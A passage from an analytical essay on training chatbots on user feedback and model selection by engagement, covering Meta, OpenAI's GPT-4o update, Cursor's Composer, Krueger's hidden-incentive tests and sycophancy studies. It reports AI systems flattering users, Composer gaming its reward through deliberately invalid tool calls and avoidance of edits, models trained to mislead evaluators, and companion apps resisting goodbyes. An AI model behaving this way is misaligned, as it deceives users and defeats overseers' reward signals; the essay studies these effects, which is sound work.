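| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

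The models also learned to say goodbye. People often press the heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, and training then reinforced goodbyes in the assistants' replies. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

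The goodbyes probably caused little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2% more of its replies. Even if each extra "bye" had doubled the chance of a heart, hearts would have risen by only 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on experts' comparisons. On that model's scale, the fall from 1.53 to 1.28 corresponds to preferring the baseline's reply in about 56% of comparisons. The hearts model was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. It would therefore have done little to stop an assistant from falsely reassuring the café owner about her location.

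The earlier arithmetic helps explain why training on heart reactions was enough to teach the assistant to say goodbye. The reward model's training data contained 100,000 hearts, or about 100 million messages at one heart per thousand. Detecting that "bye" raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000 messages containing the word, which means roughly a million messages overall, and Meta had about ninety times that many.

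A weaker tactic would have been much harder to learn. Suppose it appeared in 1% of messages and raised the chance of a heart by a relative 2.5%, the equivalent of positive ratings rising from 80% to 82%. Detecting that effect would take about 1.25 billion messages, more than ten times as many as Meta had. The hearts experiment therefore shows that one reaction per thousand messages can be enough to learn from when a feature has a large effect.

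### Meta's character chatbots

Meta has since published a longer account of training on user conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team explicitly aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch did so in week-long live tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them. Some of the gain came from new features such as image generation.

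Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict users' own reactions, including thumbs-up, hearts and whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. It concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delay.** Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the model favoured wordy answers over questions.
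- **Endings.** Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- **Topics.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. The model could therefore predict a reaction by recognizing the topic, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier mood.** The model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed in previous turns.

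The last problem matters most for user influence. If a reward model gives higher scores to replies that follow a happy message, an assistant could get higher scores by making the user happy first. Meta's training didn't reward this, because it used stored conversations and changed only the final reply. Training that used the same reward model to score whole conversations would reward it. However, a happy user may have been getting good answers all along, so the pattern doesn't prove that mood itself changes ratings.

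The team ended up using predicted reactions only to help choose replies for the model to imitate, partly because version 12 failed. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, people used the characters 2.9% less. Version 12 also overused emoji. The test revealed the failure because the reward model's prediction was wrong and engagement fell. It would not have revealed a problem with a version that raised engagement by making users more dependent.

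In one smaller experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous verdicts. Both matched unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. Disagreement between annotators evidently averaged out. In another small experiment, the researchers removed emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them. The policy's use of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages. So a habit can grow during training even when it is hidden from the reward model.

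### OpenAI: the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model answered that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

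The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI did not disclose what share of replies users rated, how much weight the reward had or how much it raised approval. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a low rating rate would have produced plenty of data. If users received an average of ten replies a week and rated one reply in a thousand, OpenAI would have collected five million ratings a week.

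Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the assistant over-optimized for its scores. The standard checks did not reveal this. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people who tried the update in live tests seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

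OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. This explanation fits the earlier formula for combined rewards, in which a modest change in the weights can reverse the direction of training even if users like flattery no more than before.

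In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But they also report that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic.

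The reward added in April can't explain sycophancy that was already there in March, though earlier training on thumbs data might. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI says it already used thumbs data to shape its models. The new reward may have strengthened an existing tendency, as the covariance formula predicts when flattering replies score higher. To isolate the reward's effect, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the update that differed only in that reward, and neither of its statements includes such a comparison.

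### Cursor: a new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI assistant, Composer, that writes and changes programs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on users' responses to its work in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, they collect billions of fragments of text from interactions with the current version, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model and test it. They can release a new version as often as every five hours.

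Because of this speed, nearly all the data come from the version they are training. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say they need large batches to see progress. In a live test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid requests to tools, such as a broken command to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid requests, so Composer received no negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

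The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code that it didn't write could not lower its score. This problem was harder to recognize because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Ratings of ordinary assistants have a gap like the one Cursor found in its treatment of broken requests. If a developer trains only on rated conversations, a model could raise its average rating without satisfying users any better, by doing anything that makes dissatisfied users leave without pressing thumbs-down.

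Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object. The researchers treat each hack as a bug report. This is persuasive for code, where a broken request soon becomes obvious, but less so for influence, because a user whose standards have changed may not see anything to object to. The researchers also assume that the reward captures what users want, but influence can change what users want.

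Frequent releases leave less time to notice a gradual change. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, a soothing tactic went from 1% of replies to 90% in seventeen rounds. At one round every five hours, seventeen rounds would take about three and a half days. Each of Cursor's updates presumably changes the model much less than a round in that example did, but small changes in the same direction would still add up.

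The shopping site Taobao also retrains a language model on users' behavior. The model suggests searches on the homepage and doesn't converse with shoppers. *AIGQ* (2026) describes daily reinforcement learning with clicks as part of the reward, which raised the click-through rate in a ten-day live test.

Other developers may soon get far more feedback from each conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) studies how to train on users' next messages without any ratings, so that each reply a user answers becomes a training example. Companies also use conversations less automatically. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models.

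### Why the habits were shallow

Warmth, goodbyes, flattery and broken tool requests each fit in a single reply, are easy for a model to produce, and soon affect its score. Both Meta projects trained on one reply at a time, and Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The earlier calculations predict that, under these conditions, a model will learn common, simple habits with large effects well before it learns a plan to win a user's trust.

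Whether an assistant learned to ask more or fewer questions depended on details of the reward. Meta's models asked fewer because hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation. Composer asked more because a question couldn't lower its score for code. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's replies by whether the user would answer, the share that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. We can't tell from these changes whether users needed the questions. An assistant talking to the café owner might stop asking about passing trade under one reward and ask too many questions under another.

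Longer-term rewards could make the habits less shallow. OpenAI blamed the April update partly on focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor expects its assistant to work for hours before the user returns to judge the result. Such rewards should penalize flattery that people come to regret, but they also reinforce influence that takes time to work.

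None of these companies reported measuring whether training changed users' beliefs or preferences. In their live tests, some models led users to press more hearts, keep more code or come back more often. But better or more agreeable replies could have caused all of this without changing what anyone believed or wanted. Most of the companies already assigned users to versions at random, so they could have asked people in each group the same questions about their beliefs and preferences before and after the test.

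The closest evidence about effects on users' minds comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases make it plausible that the chatbot seriously influenced users, but without a comparison group they can't establish how much of the harm it caused. They also can't show that training on feedback taught it to act this way. OpenAI has since described using AI models to search past conversations for users whose mood worsens, in order to find faults in ChatGPT's behaviour. The same measurements could also be used as a reward, which would train ChatGPT directly to affect users' moods.

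## Choosing between model versions by how users respond

When training scores each reply separately, it doesn't reward an assistant for bringing a user back the following week. But developers also build several versions of an assistant, try them on real users and keep the one that does best. If they judge each version by a week of ratings or return visits, they select for any effect on users that improved those measures, including effects that took several conversations to develop. This can happen even if every update to the model's weights was based only on scores for single replies.

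### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with very small learners. They built two "unit tests" in which a learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing later conditions.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by accepting a slightly larger error now.

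The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learner on immediate reward alone, so it should defect. Cooperating corresponds to influencing a user in a way that lowers the rating now but raises a later one.

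Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed both tests, almost never using the hidden route. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate results, and the measure of performance did not change, but the learners often failed both tests when populations were large and intervals were short.

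This is partly because selection covers a longer period than each learner's own training. But learners failed even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and is now benefiting. The same could happen with assistants. If a developer tested versions for a week but counted only the last day's ratings, a version that had spent the first six days making its users easier to please would still have an advantage.

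This correlation can reveal the incentive even without selection between learners. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action from experience, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although it too counted only immediate reward. This happened only from a favourable starting point, but it shows that a horizon of zero doesn't guarantee that an incentive stays hidden.

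### Simulated readers, and a fix that didn't carry over

The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article, in which a small neural network predicted what readers would click. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, selecting for accuracy every ten steps in one condition and not at all in the other.

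With selection, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and ended up further from where they began. The mix of readers shifted faster too, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, so it seems only fairly accurate predictors could benefit from changing their readers. The simulation made readers changeable by design, so it shows that selection can increase the change, but not how easily real readers change.

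Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner leaves before it can benefit from the changes it made. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, it did not significantly affect how fast or how far readers changed. The researchers think it is unsuitable there because the copies become different over time, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong for another.

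A developer could try something similar by giving each user a different version every day and counting only that day's ratings. If one version made users easier to please, most of the resulting higher ratings would then go to other versions. Rotation would help less if the developer counted return visits, because a version would still get credit for bringing its users back the next day. Rotation would also make it harder to trace slow harms to the version that caused them.

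### How much a choice between versions can teach

A developer chooses between model versions a few times a year, while population-based training can make thousands of selections. Each choice among $k$ versions supplies at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, because it has only $k$ possible outcomes. It can also make any trait at most $k$ times as likely, just as best-of-$N$ sampling can make any trait of a reply at most $N$ times as likely.

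Suppose one version in a million has, by chance, an elaborate strategy for winning users' trust. If the developer chooses among five versions, the chance of releasing one with that strategy is at most five in a million. But if three in ten versions happen to foster attachment, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five does, and a developer who selects for return visits may well pick it.

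Many traits, such as warmth, vary by degree. If a trait is normally distributed across versions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its correlation with the developer's metric is $\rho$, choosing the best of $k$ versions raises the trait by an average of

$$\rho\,e_k\,\sigma,$$

where $e_k$ is how far the best of $k$ random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations.

| Versions compared, $k$ | Bits at most | $e_k$ |
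|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |

With a correlation of 0.3, choosing once among five versions raises the trait by about a third of a standard deviation. If the developer builds each release on the last, and new versions keep varying as much as before, eight releases raise it by 2.8 standard deviations. Only about one in 400 of the original versions would have had that much of the trait.

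Those eight choices supply fewer than 19 bits. Morris and colleagues improved a model's maths by adjusting 13 numbers, which held 208 bits in total. Supplying that many bits would take ninety such releases. Choosing between versions over a handful of releases can therefore make an assistant noticeably clingier, but it can't produce a complicated plan that training hadn't already produced.

The limit applies only to the choice between versions. If developers study why a version won and use what they learn to design the next ones, those designs bring in more information. Nie and colleagues describe the development of Meta's character chatbots as climbing a landscape whose height is engagement. The team collected conversations with each deployed version, used reward models to estimate which changes would increase engagement, and trained the next version to make them.

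### What averaging does to noise

A live test avoids two of the problems with learning from single ratings. It needs no credit assignment, because it attributes users' behavior to the model version as a whole. And if the metric is return visits, every user supplies a result, including those who never rate a response.

Suppose half of all users come back the next day and a new version raises this by half a percentage point. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before, the number of users needed for each version is about

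$$2\times7.84\times\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.005^2}\approx157{,}000.$$

The factor of two is there because the developer has to estimate the return rate for both versions. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a test of this size would involve a tiny fraction of them.

However, averaging also dilutes the effect of rare behaviour. In the earlier example, a soothing tactic raised positive ratings from 80% to 82%, and the assistant used it in 1% of conversations. The tactic therefore raises a version's average approval rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 63 million rated conversations per version, whereas an analyst who could identify the soothing conversations would need only 3,100 of them. If the assistant soothed users in every conversation, about 6,300 rated conversations per version would be enough. Live tests are therefore much better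 at selecting a general manner, such as warmth or eagerness to continue, than a tactic the assistant uses only with a few vulnerable users.

The length of the test also limits which effects count. Meta's seven-day tests and Chai's thirty-day test were too short to reward influence that takes three months to work, or to penalize influence that users regret after three months.

### A chatbot selected for next-day returns

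*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated selection of this kind on Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The team changed only the chatbot's written instructions, not the model's weights. In each cycle, AI agents analysed conversations from the previous deployment and proposed new instructions. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the team compared up to three of the proposals with the current instructions in a live test lasting about 48 hours. The team excluded any that did worse on its offline tests for safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one that most increased the share of users returning the next day. If none increased it, the team kept the existing instructions.

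Over eight cycles, the measured gains compounded to 29.4%. That figure is too high because choosing the largest measured gain tends to favor lucky measurements. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimated a relative gain of 13.2%. Only two cycles gave a convincing result on their own, but the corrected total was clearly above zero from the fifth cycle onward. The effects of selecting on noisy results can evidently add up, much as those of small training updates do.

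Each cycle offered at most four options, so the choices supplied no more than 16 bits of information in total. But the agents had read thousands of conversations before writing their proposals, and much of the improvement may have come from that.

Zhu and colleagues defend return visits as a measure because users who engage more with Ash also see their depression symptoms improve more. But people who are getting better may be more willing to continue, so this association doesn't rule out that some of the gain came from dependence. Their test for sycophancy would detect some unhealthy ways of bringing people back, but an assistant can foster attachment without agreeing with everything a user says.

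### Which metrics developers use

OpenAI's choice of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o is the best-documented case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In live tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI released it.

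OpenAI similarly says that its live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and that it launched the update because of positive signals from users. Choosing among a handful of versions supplies only two or three bits of information, too little to create HH's flattery from nothing, so the flattery was already present in the candidate. The live test might have caught the problem, but it measured much the same thing as the new training reward and so favoured HH. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when live test results are good.

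Developers' public statements mostly concern the time users spend in their products. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) is more categorical: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

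These statements are compatible with selecting versions by return visits. Time spent and return visits can also diverge, as they did in Chai's test, so a developer could ignore time spent and still favour a version that users become attached to.

Pressure to gain users continued after the GPT-4o episode. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman then called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that relying on such feedback had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. OpenAI also missed its target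 of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

At least one developer has directly tracked how much time users spend with its chatbot. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They also obtained the written instructions for Grok's companion characters, including one to be extremely jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration. A developer can use such instructions to encourage attachment without selecting model versions that produce it.

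### Whether users' choices favour influence

People tend to choose agreeable assistants when they can compare. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. An effect this large would show up in a test with a few dozen users, though it reflects the assistant tailoring its responses to users and need not involve any change in the users themselves.

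Public rankings can create similar pressure. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured developers could test many private variants there and publish only the best. Because each vote covers a single conversation, the rankings reward models for pleasing people immediately, but not for influence that takes days.

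Evidence about attachment is weaker. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may not be the cause, since users who are already absorbed may both write such messages and stay longer. Even so, if the association also held between model versions, a developer who selected for long conversations would favour versions that produce more of these exchanges.

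Users who become attached to a model can then affect which versions stay available. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let people choose a friendlier personality. Fortune (2026) reports that devoted users had saved GPT-4o from retirement once and protested again when OpenAI set a final date in February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still used it daily. This resembles the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which a system keeps serving preferences that it may have helped to create. The lock-in was temporary in this case, because OpenAI retired the model despite the protests.

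If selection by users' reactions were strong and nothing opposed it, assistants should be getting steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found only a small upward trend since 2024, which could easily be chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to match the chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic. But developers have meanwhile been working against sycophancy, and GPT-5 was less validating than the model it replaced, so their efforts may have offset the effect of selection. The trend is also weak evidence about attachment, which a version can foster without being more agreeable.

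## Whether the tailoring seen in today's assistants was learned from reward

Assistants flatter people, back down when contradicted and, in some companion apps, plead with users not to leave. Users give agreeable replies higher ratings, and OpenAI thinks thumbs-up data probably amplified the flattery in its April 2025 update. But a model can also pick up these habits without any reward, so they are weaker evidence against the sceptic than they seem. The table lists four explanations and what each predicts.

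| Explanation | When the behaviour should appear | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | In the base model | It follows patterns in ordinary writing, such as deference to experts |
| Instruction tuning (training on example replies) and persona design | When the model learns to answer as an assistant or play a character | It changes with the examples or the character's instructions |
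| Reward for single replies | When training on ratings begins | It grows where agreeable replies score higher and shrinks where they score lower |
| Reward for having changed the user | When training on ratings begins | It favours replies that change people, and fades if the raters are people the assistant hasn't affected |

More than one can be true, because reward amplifies habits that the starting model already has. Only the last explanation involves user influence.

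### The dispute over base models

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies that stated an opinion, each followed by a two-choice question on the same subject. Large models tended to choose the answer that matched the biography, even before any reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training neither increased the tendency nor removed it. On this evidence, imitation of human text could explain sycophancy by itself.

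The blogger nostalgebraist found this startling, because a base model has no obvious reason to expect an "Assistant" to share the user's views. Nostalgebraist reported in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) that OpenAI's base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing the end of the prompt raised this only to 56.7%. Among OpenAI's models, only some later ones with further training agreed with users clearly more often than chance.

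Both results may be right. Anthropic usually began by training its models to behave as if they had just read examples of a polite, helpful assistant, so the model it tested may not have been a pure base model. But Wei and colleagues (2023) also found tailoring in Google's larger base models, and instruction tuning increased it.

### Following a model through its training

Some developers now publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such model families for sycophancy. Three tests measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user argued against it, how often it shared the user's opinions, and how often it validated users or avoided challenging them when they asked for advice. Preference training here means training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The table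 shows the percentage of sycophantic responses.

| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
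| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On personal advice, the models' sycophancy rose 27 to 35 points between the base version and the end of instruction tuning. This is good evidence that most of the sycophancy in these models arose before preference training.

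Reward may still be indirectly responsible. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from commercial models that had already been trained on preferences. A model that imitates a flattering assistant learns to flatter without being rewarded for it, but that assistant may have learned to flatter from reward.

A rise in sycophancy during preference training also doesn't prove that agreement was rewarded. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy emerged in OLMo 3 at this stage. They traced it to the teacher model used to create the training data, whose sycophancy passed to the new model even through neutral examples. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

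OLMo 3's last training stage is the best candidate in the table for tailoring learned directly from reward. This stage used reinforcement learning on general chat as well as maths and code, and it raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. Someone would have to repeat the stage without the chat reward to find out whether that reward caused the increase.

### Agreeing and backing down

Studies of training stages still disagree. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that base models follow misleading hints much less than their trained versions do, and concluded that later training largely creates this tendency. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours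 as one and from counting changed answers.

They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". For a model whose own answer is $a$, they measured its lead over the suggested answer $b$, and how much of that lead the claim removed:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{without claim}}-\text{gap}_{\text{with claim}}.$$

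The model switches to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a claim pushes two models by 2. A model that gave its own answer 60% and $b$ 30% had a gap of 0.7, so it can switch, but one that gave them 95% and 2% had a gap of 3.9, so it won't. Later training makes models give their own answers much higher probability, so they may switch less often even if the user's claim pushes them just as much.

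By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. This is consistent with the models imitating human text. But just mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of the apparent deference is a tendency to repeat what the prompt contains.

The tendency to back down when challenged developed differently. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often. This increase was already present after instruction tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

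Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 models. They supplied the assistant's first verdict on a moral question, so that every version started from the same answer, and then had the user disagree. Most of the models began backing down before post-training. How often a model backed down typically changed by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the final version, rising in some models and falling in others.

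In OLMo 3, however, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers added instruction data to the later part of pretraining. A modern base model may therefore already have learned from examples of assistants, which makes it a poor test of what ordinary human text teaches.

Huang and Cai also found that later training largely determines which questions a model backs down on, even when the average rate of backing down hardly changes. A small change in that average therefore doesn't rule out learning from reward, because a model could become more agreeable on some subjects and firmer on others.

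Shapira and colleagues give a reason why preference training can push either way. For a prompt that contains a false belief, take every pair of an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$, and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right].$$

If a standard reward model can fit people's choices exactly, it gives agreeing replies a higher average score than corrections only when $B$ is positive. $B$ can be negative even when people usually prefer agreement. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is outrageous. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

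### Training that misled raters

A model can echo a user's opinion without changing it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing whether training leads models to make people believe something false in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

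A reward model, trained either on judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, scored the answers to questions. For programming tasks, the model being trained was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people checked programs. Afterwards, 35 paid evaluators spent up to three minutes on each answer, and ten students spent up to ten minutes on each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

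| | Questions, judgments of arguments | Questions, Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and even faulty ones often passed the tests evaluators wrote. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled evaluators much less often.

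The models knew nothing about the evaluators' opinions, so they weren't tailoring their arguments to them. This looks more like influence. In the first set-up, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The arguments probably gave some evaluators false beliefs, though nobody recorded what the evaluators would have thought without them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. The stories were cut so short in training that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right and could reward little except a convincing argument.

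They repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with the full stories, a newer model, and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the evaluation with people.

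Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never rewarded or prompted deception of humans.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on paid raters' judgments teaches models to mislead. As Chandna and colleagues recognize, it matters less for user feedback, because users often can't check what they are told; the café owner, for example, has no figures on passing trade. But an assistant usually has a better chance of finding the right answer than a model that had seen only the start of a story, and in the corrected experiment, reward and accuracy rose together. Training is most likely to teach persuasion where neither the assistant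 nor the person rating it can tell which answer is right.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the narrower claim that ratings can reward misleading language. It reports that training on evaluators' ratings raised the share of replies with the top score to more than 80% and made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) more common. These findings describe the replies and don't establish how much readers' beliefs changed.

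### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps look like a clearer case of learned influence, because many make more money when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play users of six popular apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers collected and classified 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app.

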